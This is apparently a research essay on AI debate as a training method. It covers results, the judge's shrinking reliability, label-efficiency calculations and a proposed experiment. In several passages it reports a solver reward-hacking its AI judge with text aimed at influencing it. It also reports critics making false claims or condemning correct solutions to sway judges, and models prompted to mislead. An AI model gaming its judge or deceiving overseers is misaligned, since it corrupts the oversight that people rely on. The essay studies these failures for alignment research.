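| Reward | Runs | Peak policy accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Correct answer | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

With the single-model baseline as the floor, gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

The floor in this calculation is a model that has already learned a good deal from the judge. If the model started at 66%, for example, the baseline, which used no critic, achieved 59% of the improvement that correct answers produced, and debate achieved 77%.

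The percentage is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If another run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats every attempt as independent, although attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If this correlation reduced the effective number of attempts to a third, the probability would be about 96%, which is still fairly good evidence.

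Each run's best step was chosen and scored on the same validation attempts. This inflates every peak, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly lucky. The effect is larger for a run that stays near its peak for a long time, as debate did, because there are more good steps to choose from. The reported interval implies that each debate run's peak was measured on about 1,600 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With ten equally good steps and independent errors, the best measurement would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.6 points on average.

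The real inflation is probably smaller, because measurements at nearby steps overlap and the baseline's peak is also somewhat inflated. Debate's accuracy also stayed near its peak for many steps, which a single lucky measurement would not produce. So debate probably reached a higher level, but reporting the gain to two decimal places overstates how precisely it is known. Choosing the step on half the validation problems and measuring its accuracy on the other half would remove the inflation.

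### What happened to the judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. It fell steadily during training in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

The judge never changed, so any fall in the coefficient must come from the solutions it read. One innocent explanation is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Another is that the coefficient depends on the share of right answers, but this effect is small. For a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, raising the model's accuracy from 60% to 75% lowers the coefficient only from 0.53 to 0.52. Neither explanation fits a baseline whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

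In the transcripts, the baseline solver appears to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained one kind of non-mathematical text that served to influence the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts. Some critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem and rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

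### Runs with a weaker judge

If debate helps because the judge can draw on the critic's ability, it should help a weaker judge more. To test this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate with a critique followed by the solver's rebuttal.

The judge's correlation with the truth held up best with the rebuttal, next best with the critique alone and worst in the baseline. Policy accuracy followed the same order. Policies trained with the rebuttal and the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained with one critique and the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

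In those two nearly equal cases, the judge's correlation fell at a similar rate but from different starting levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor judge also slows learning. If they are right, a single measurement of judge accuracy before training won't predict which procedure trains the better model.

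In the debates, critics facing the weakened judge often made false claims about the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the solver's second turn became more combative.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the players to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers started with very low accuracy, but training raised it to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. This happened in the baseline as well as in debate, so it mostly reflects reinforcement learning rather than debate. With the weakened judge, training with a misleading solver and a misleading critic reached roughly the same peak accuracy as ordinary debate, even though the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues note that prompted dishonesty is a mild test, since a model that had learned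 to deceive might not stop so readily.

### Peak accuracy or final accuracy

The 45% figure comes from comparing each method at its best point in training. Finding that point requires correct answers, which a team relying on a judge would usually not have. The team would choose when to stop training some other way and might well stop too late.

This pattern is common when a model learns from an imperfect reward. In a lecture on RLHF, Lambert describes how optimising such a reward first improves performance on the true objective and then makes it worse. The baseline's accuracy declined after its peak while debate's levelled off, so comparing peaks favours the baseline.

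Suppose the baseline had fallen to 66% by the end of training, while debate finished at 74% and the ground-truth run at 77%. Debate would then lead by eight points instead of two, and recover 73% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important in practice than the higher peak. Experimenters should report both the peak and the final value, because a team can use the peak only if it has enough labels to choose a stopping point, and otherwise needs the final value.

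However, using the final value may be unfair to the baseline. Some warning signs in this experiment were visible without knowing the correct answers. Anyone who had read a few solutions would have noticed text addressed to the judge in most of them, and the judge's shrinking evaluations were easy to measure. A sensible developer would have stopped training or changed the reward. A fair baseline for a team without labels would use a stopping rule based only on such signs, and its accuracy would probably lie between the peak and the final value. Subtler hacking could escape such a rule.

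Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler ways of protecting the judge without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Both did worse than the plain baseline. They also mention retraining the judge during training and constraining the optimisation, and expect debate to hold up better than either as models improve. They did not run those comparisons, so debate has beaten the simplest form of RLAIF but has not been tested against every way of making it more robust.

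### Whether slower learning explains the result

The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's rate to keep the two roles stable, and its solver got only about half of each batch. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so some of debate's apparent robustness could be due to slower training.

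The obvious control is a baseline at the lower rate. Kenton and colleagues describe their baseline as three runs with different random seeds and report none at the lower rate. They attribute debate's slower progress partly to the rate but do not discuss whether the rate also explains the stability.

The shape of the curves is some evidence against this explanation. Debate's validation accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held for the rest. Matches between solvers and critics from different stages also suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by then. If the lower rate only slowed training, it would stretch the baseline's rise and fall by the same factor, so the decline would come later but would not give way to a long plateau.

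However, a lower learning rate can affect more than training speed. Smaller updates may let the model settle more precisely on a good solution, which would raise the peak, or may keep it from reaching the distant strategies that exploit the judge. One more baseline run, with the same learning rate and amount of solver training as debate, would do much to settle the question.

The same problem affects the runs with a weakened judge. With three turns to choose from, only about a third of the batch trained the opening solution, so the procedures that kept the judge most reliable also trained the solution least. The rebuttal can still be useful, since accuracy improved too, but the procedures might rank in this order because of how much each one trained the solution.

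Runs with a critic that does not learn would be another useful control, because they keep the extra text but remove the competition. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used frozen critics and got results similar to or worse than the baseline. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training and found nearly the reverse. An ordinary critic produced most of the gain, and a stronger one added no clear improvement.

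The two findings may both be right. Selection chooses among solutions the model has already written, so the solver never learns a frozen critic's blind spots. In real training, it could find and exploit them over many updates. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of the frozen-critic runs, and this part of their case is much weaker than the main comparison.

### An equal budget of labels

Neither the baseline nor the debate policy used ground-truth labels in training. The experiment therefore shows that debate improves accuracy without additional labels, but it does not measure whether debate reduces the number of labels needed.

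Experimenters could express debate's advantage over the baseline as a number of ground-truth labels. They would train models on correct answers to larger and larger sets of problems and record the accuracy each time. If 3,000 labelled problems produced a model as accurate as the baseline and 5,000 produced one as accurate as the debate-trained model, adding the critic would improve accuracy as much as adding 2,000 labels. Kenton and colleagues already have two points on such a curve, from the full training set and the smaller one, but they used the smaller set to study overfitting.

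A team with some labels could use them to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy to provide a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict. The critic's difficulty in convincing the judge of errors it could learn to recognise may be one reason debate stopped short of the ceiling.

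### A smaller experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Wells and colleagues compared two forms of debate with two single-model baselines, one trained with the judge's reward and the other with ground-truth reward. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the solver; in the longer one, the solver then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again.

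With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced higher policy accuracy than consultancy, the judge-rewarded baseline, but lower accuracy than ground-truth reward. The order was the same in the Google DeepMind experiment. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, there was no clear difference in policy accuracy among the four methods. This judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do very little to improve its judgments.

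However, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer form of debate with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to strongly condemn solutions whether or not they contained errors. With the stronger judge, the same change was slower and milder.

Policy accuracy still kept rising. The researchers suggest that the solver still did best by giving its best solution, even when the judge would probably reject it. Their training method supports this explanation because it compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem, so a judge that becomes harsher towards every solution also lowers the average. The solver can keep learning as long as right solutions win somewhat more often than wrong ones, as in the example where judge accuracy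 was 38%.

The results are too limited to establish how much debate helps. Each curve comes from one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The researchers spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the baseline, and acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They also did not include a run with a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement under every reward may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit.

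The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the judge remained reliable in one but not the other. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable judge, harder problems and strict word limits, and without those limits their critic also came to dominate. Neither of the factors Wells and colleagues blame, that the critic had the last word and that it had no incentive to be honest, can explain the difference, because both were also true of the main debate runs at Google DeepMind. Based on this work, Carro and colleagues consider debate a promising training method, but they regard judge exploitation as unsolved.

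In both experiments, the solver's reward would have misled a team without access to the correct answers. In the Google DeepMind baseline, reward rose while the model got worse at mathematics. In the longer debates before the weak judge, the solver improved even though it lost most of the time.

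## How many labels debate uses

The training experiments show how accurate a policy became, but not how many labels it needed to reach that accuracy. A learning curve for each method, plotting policy accuracy against the number of labels used, would show this.

### Reading a learning curve

In the invented example below, a team that uses debate must first use 2,000 labels to train a judge, while the baseline doesn't need this step. The ratios give debate's label efficiency.

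| Policy accuracy | Baseline's labels | Debate's labels, without judge training | Debate's labels, all | Ratio without judge training | Ratio with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 500 | 500 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | Never reached | 10,000 | 12,000 | None | None |

An experimenter reporting a single ratio could choose any value from 0.2 to 3.3 without misstating the results. If a team needs only 65% accuracy, it should avoid debate here, although debate is its only option if it needs 80%.

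The curves also show how accurate each policy is for the same budget. With 2,000 labels, the baseline reaches 70%, while the debate team has just finished training its judge. With 5,000, debate is ahead. This comparison works at any budget, even if one method never reaches the target accuracy. But a gap of a few points corresponds to far more labels where the baseline's curve is nearly flat than where it is steep.

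No published debate experiment seems to have plotted policy accuracy against the number of labels for both debate and a baseline. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps. Their judge voted eight times on every attempt, so comparing steps also compares votes if both methods used the same batch size. On that assumption, debate needed more votes to reach its peak accuracy than the baseline did.

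When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline lost less accuracy on new problems than the model trained on correct answers did. They do not describe a matching debate run. The result shows that a label budget depends on both the number of questions and the number of verdicts on each. Eight verdicts on each of 1,000 questions and one verdict on each of 8,000 questions both use 8,000 verdicts, but they may not train equally good models.

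The checkpoints in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* all depended on the same number of judge verdicts, so they don't form a learning curve that shows the effect of adding verdicts. They all come from the last round of training, which used one pool of about 15,000 pairs of speeches, and the judge had scored every pair before that round began.

### Labels missing from the count

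Researchers also use labels before and after the training run. Claims about supervision rarely include these labels, although some studies report enough information to count them.

| Study | What the labels did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained the judge to imitate human verdicts | 851 on debates, 760 on consultancies |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Trained the judge on correct answers | Up to 1,586 |
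| Michael and colleagues | Told judges whether they had been right | 413, one per session |
| Michael and colleagues | Selected hard questions with agreed answers | About 9 human answers per question |

Arnesen and colleagues point out that their debaters improved the judge's accuracy without being trained on a reward based on correct answers. But the judge had learned from 1,611 human verdicts. The researchers reused these from earlier experiments, whereas a team working on a new subject would have to collect its own.

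They estimate that about 10% of those verdicts were wrong, which seems low. People in the Khan experiment were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, and the New York judges did worse. Even at the Khan experiment's accuracy rates, about 17% of the 1,611 verdicts would be wrong, unless the selected transcripts were easier to judge than average.

Before training to win debates, the debaters imitated 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo. A preference model had picked each speech from 32 versions, which took about 64,000 scores, three times the number of verdicts in the later training. Scores from a model are easy to get, but a comparison that counts model verdicts should include them.

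In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a judge and debaters together on questions about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters learned to win, and the judge learned to predict the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over debaters of different strengths.

Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same answers but without the arguments, and its accuracy stayed at about 67%. The main judge's lead over the blind judge grew from 5.9 points to 10.7, so the labels taught the main judge something about assessing arguments. Any claim that debate saved labels in a setup like this would have to count the correct answers used in training, since a rival method could have used them to train the policy directly.

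Human judges learn from labels as well. Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every session and held regular meetings to discuss what had gone wrong, because they wanted to see what practised judges could achieve. The judges who reached 84% accuracy after human debates had therefore received a lot of feedback.

Choosing the questions required human labels before any debate began. For each question, five people had answered after 45 seconds with the story, and three or five others had answered without a time limit. Michael and colleagues kept questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all the untimed readers got right. This averages about nine answers for each question they used, plus the answers to questions they rejected. The experiment needed these labels, but debate itself needs them only if training also requires questions with one right answer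 and one tempting wrong one.

The labels used for tuning are harder to count. Arnesen and colleagues tried several reward formulas and learning rates and compared the resulting debaters in matches. This required more verdicts from the judge but no correct answers. Kenton and colleagues tried three word limits for the critic and found similar peak accuracy with each, so a team copying the method might not need labels to choose one.

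Choosing a checkpoint can take more labels than training. If a policy's true accuracy is 75%, a team needs 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 1,875 graded solutions to measure it with a standard error of one percentage point. If the team has reference answers, it can use the same 1,875 to grade every checkpoint. If experts have to read each solution, they need to grade a new set for each checkpoint, so comparing 20 checkpoints takes 37,500 expert verdicts. The second case is more likely in the kind of work for which people want debate.

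### How much a verdict records

Labels also differ in how much information they contain. In the Arnesen experiment, the judge gave a probability, and the researchers compared several ways of turning it into a training signal. One used only which of two speeches the judge preferred, as the standard training method does. Others also used the strength of that preference.

Every method that kept the size of the preference worked better. Two of them produced debaters that won 71% and 67% of debates against the debater trained on plain preferences. Using the judge's probability directly worked slightly better still. The gain required no extra verdicts, so recording probabilities for debate but only yes-or-no answers for the baseline would give debate an unfair advantage.

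### Converting accuracy into labels

The conversion from verdict accuracy to labels starts by treating a judge's errors as random noise. Write +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A judge with accuracy a reports the true value with probability a and the opposite value otherwise, so the average verdict on a right answer is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

At 84% accuracy, the signal is 0.68 of its full strength, and at 74%, it is 0.48. The random error in an average of n verdicts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To keep the signal equally clear relative to the error, n has to grow in proportion to

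1 / (2a − 1)².

Angluin and Laird obtained the same factor in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), an early theoretical paper on learning from randomly mislabelled data. They studied a learner that has a finite set of rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. They showed that a number of examples proportional to this factor is enough for that learner.

| Accuracy of verdicts | Verdicts needed to replace one correct label |
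|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 84% | 2.2 |
| 74% | 4.3 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 54% | 156 |

Raising judges' accuracy from 74% to 84%, the difference between consultancy and debate in New York, therefore halves the number of verdicts needed. The earlier formula for comparing versions of consultancy, a(1 − a) / (2a − 1)², would give a saving of 2.9 to one, but it applies to repeated verdicts on a single answer, where a perfect judge leaves no noise to average out. A model learning a general skill needs many examples even from a perfect judge. The simpler formula accounts for this, so two to one is the safer estimate for training.

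By the same calculation, if 10% of the 1,611 verdicts that trained the Arnesen judge were wrong, they were worth about 1,030 correct labels, or about 700 if 17% were wrong.

The conversion is very sensitive to the baseline when the baseline is close to chance. Khan's model judge was right 54% of the time after consultancy and about 76% after debate, which converts to a saving of about 40 to one. If the judge had been right 60% of the time after consultancy, the saving would have been less than seven to one.

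### Errors that more labels do not remove

The conversion fails when some questions mislead most judges. In an invented example, judges are right 74% of the time on every question after consultancy. After debate, they are right 90% of the time on nine questions in ten but only 30% on the tenth, where the wrong answer is easier to defend, so their overall accuracy is 84%. The table shows how often a majority verdict is right as the team collects more verdicts on each question.

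| Verdicts per question | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 7 | 92% | 91% |
| 25 | 99.5% | 90% |

Debate is better when a team can collect one or three verdicts per question, but worse when it can collect seven. Its accuracy falls slightly at the high end because additional verdicts make the majority more likely to be wrong on the difficult tenth of questions. The 1/(2a − 1)² formula would have predicted a constant two-to-one advantage for debate.

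The New York data contain some evidence on which kind of error is more common. Some questions had more than one session, so Michael and colleagues could check whether verdicts on the same question tended to agree. If certain questions fooled everyone, correctness would vary much less within a question than across all sessions. They found no such pattern. The variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall for human debates, and 0.21 and 0.20 for human consultancies.

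This favours the random-noise formula, but only weakly. Questions averaged about one and a half sessions each, so few had a second verdict. Different people argued in repeated sessions, so a debater who missed a quotation in one might have been replaced by one who found it in the next. When one trained model argues every case, it will tend to miss the same quotation each time, so errors that looked random with 19 human speakers could become systematic.

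The conversion also applies a judge's accuracy at one moment to every later label, but the policy can learn to cause errors during training. Suppose accuracy starts at 84% and falls to 60% as the policy finds the judge's weaknesses. The signal shrinks from 0.68 to 0.20, so it takes nearly 12 late verdicts to match one early verdict.

In the 2026 baseline, further verdicts lowered accuracy after it peaked. The learning curve of such a policy reaches the same accuracy twice, while rising and again while falling, so the number of labels it needs for that accuracy depends on whether anyone knows when to stop.

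A more useful estimate would come from measuring the reward gap between right and wrong answers on each group of questions, and repeating the measurement during training. The formula could then estimate roughly how many labels the next batch of verdicts will need, though it can't estimate the total for a whole training run in advance.

### When fewer labels take more hours

Debate saves judge hours only when

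time per debate verdict / time per baseline verdict < label efficiency.

The following is the longest a debate can take before it stops saving supervision, using the conversion above and assuming that debate verdicts are 84% accurate.

| Accuracy of the baseline's verdicts | Longest debate that still saves time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 11.6 times the baseline's time |
| 70% | 2.9 times |
| 74% | 2.0 times |
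| 80% | 1.3 times |

If a judge can reach 80% accuracy by reading a solution for 2 minutes, a debate has to take less than 2 minutes and 34 seconds to be worthwhile. That leaves very little time for arguments. A debate can take much longer and still be worthwhile when the judge can barely do the task alone.

Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour but report rounds and characters instead of minutes. Both measures favour debate when the speakers are human. Judges read about 11% less in a debate than in a consultancy, and if debate also halved the number of verdicts needed, total reading would fall by 56%. Time may depend more on the number of rounds, since judges had to write a reply and revise their probabilities in each one. Measured in rounds, the saving would be about two-thirds.

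The result changes when GPT-4 is the speaker. Debates averaged 3.8 rounds of 1,188 characters, or about 4,500 characters in total, and consultancies averaged 4.2 rounds of 926, or about 3,900 in total. Judges were slightly less accurate after debates, at 78% compared with 80%. Taken at face value, these figures mean debate needed 15% more verdicts and a third more reading. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so debate may not have needed more verdicts. Even so, a debate protocol that saves time with skilled speakers may not save time with poor ones.

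Michael and colleagues included judges' time in their scoring. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. Human debates averaged −0.89 and human consultancies averaged −1.24, so by this measure only debate was better than stopping at the start. With GPT-4 as the speaker, both procedures scored below −1.

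The extra rounds explain only about 0.07 of the 0.35 difference between human debate and consultancy. Most of the difference comes from the score's logarithmic term, which sharply lowers the score when a judge is confident and wrong. The penalty for each round was probably too low, since judges often stopped earlier than the scoring rule gave them reason to. Michael and colleagues suggest that the penalty left out the effort of judging another round.

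These figures exclude the debaters' time. The human debaters had to read a whole story and then write their arguments, which must have taken much longer than judging. When models debate, that work uses computation instead of human hours.

### How much of a debate a judge has to read

The theoretical paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly when the honest side plays as well as possible. The judge may inspect bits of the question or of the transcript, which can be much longer than the part the judge reads.

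To see how the number can be small, imagine a computation with about a million steps (2^20), each of which combines two earlier values. The debate runs like this:

1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step.
2. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts the computation or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's result for the step and the two values that went into it, which takes 3 more bits, and checks whether they fit.

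The judge has inspected 23 bits out of more than a million. In general, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of s steps. If Alice's final result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and a capable Bob will find such a step. He has no error to find if every step is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this extends to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. For a question described by n bits, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only in proportion to log n. The number can't be much smaller, because the verdict of a judge who inspects ℓ bits can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, ℓ must be at least log₂ n.

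These bounds apply to reading within one debate, and the theorem doesn't determine how many debates a training run would use. At 23 bits per debate, a thousand debates would require reading 23,000 bits, and a million would require 23 million. A method that requires more reading per verdict could still require less in total if the model learned from fewer verdicts.

The result also assumes that Bob can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where he can't, because a dishonest debater has split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can locate the error, even if both know there is one. In this version of debate, Bob gives a probability for each part, and Alice has to choose one that she thinks is too high or too low. If she can't identify a bad estimate, he wins on average. This protects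 the judge from some bad arguments and still requires few human judgments per debate, but it too leaves open how many debates a model needs to learn from.

In practice, a person judging a step of an argument has to understand what it claims, which may mean reading a page of background rather than three bits. The theorem makes it plausible that debates can stay short for the judge as the problems get larger, but experimenters still have to time human judges to find out how many hours that saves.

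### An experiment that would measure the saving

A suitable experiment would count human verdicts, because these are in short supply. For each method, people would judge a fixed number of cases, and the team would train a model to imitate their verdicts. That model would then reward the policy for as long as the team liked. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar reward predictor in 2018. With this design, the horizontal axis of the learning curve is simply the number of human verdicts.

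Judges should be able to see the problems in full, and the experimenters should be able to check the answers but keep them hidden from the training process. The policy should have plenty of room to improve. Five methods would be enough.

| Method | What each label is |
|---|---|
| Answer-only judging | A verdict on a solution |
| Open consultancy | A verdict on a solution and its author's defence |
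| Fixed critic | A verdict on a solution and a critique from a model that does not learn |
| Debate | A verdict on a solution and a critique from a model trained to win |
| Correct answers | A correct answer, which rewards the policy directly |

The team would train each method with label budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, starting from the same initial model each time. Intermediate checkpoints from the largest run could not replace the smaller runs, because the judge model in that run has already learned from all 8,000 labels. One-fifth of each budget would go to tuning and deciding when to stop training, so the curve would count every label a method used. A method that needed more tuning would have fewer labels left to train its judge.

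Four of the methods use verdicts, so running every budget once would take 62,000 verdicts, or more than 5,000 hours at five minutes each. The team could first use a model in place of human judges, then repeat only the 500 and 2,000 budgets with human judges, which would take 10,000 verdicts and about 830 hours.

Each method should get the same number of attempts to tune its instructions, length limits and learning rate. The solver should receive the same number of updates under every method, and the baselines should be allowed as much computation as the critic uses. Otherwise debate could outperform the baselines because its solver learned more slowly or because it used more computation.

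The team should choose its stopping rule before training. A simple rule is to use the checkpoint that does best on the labels set aside for this purpose. The team should also report the last checkpoint, because selecting on a small set of labels will sometimes give a bad one.

Experimenters need roughly 7,350 independent test answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference between policies that are about 75% accurate. Repeated attempts at the same problem add less information because they aren't independent. The label budget should exclude these test answers, since a developer using the method wouldn't need them. Training runs also differ by chance, so at least three runs at each budget would be sensible, and more if the results vary a lot.

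For each method, the experimenters should publish:

- the whole curve, with its uncertainty, plotted once against labels and once against judge hours;
- the labels needed to reach several accuracies chosen in advance, including any that a method never reached;
- the share of right answers accepted and of wrong answers rejected, measured at several points in training;
- a breakdown of the labels into judge training, tuning and stopping.

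Debate would save labels wherever its curve lay above the curves for answer-only judging, open consultancy and the fixed critic. If the fixed critic did as well as debate, a team could keep the critique and skip training models to compete. If debate's curve started below the others and crossed them later, the crossing point would be the number of labels a team needed before debate was worth setting up.
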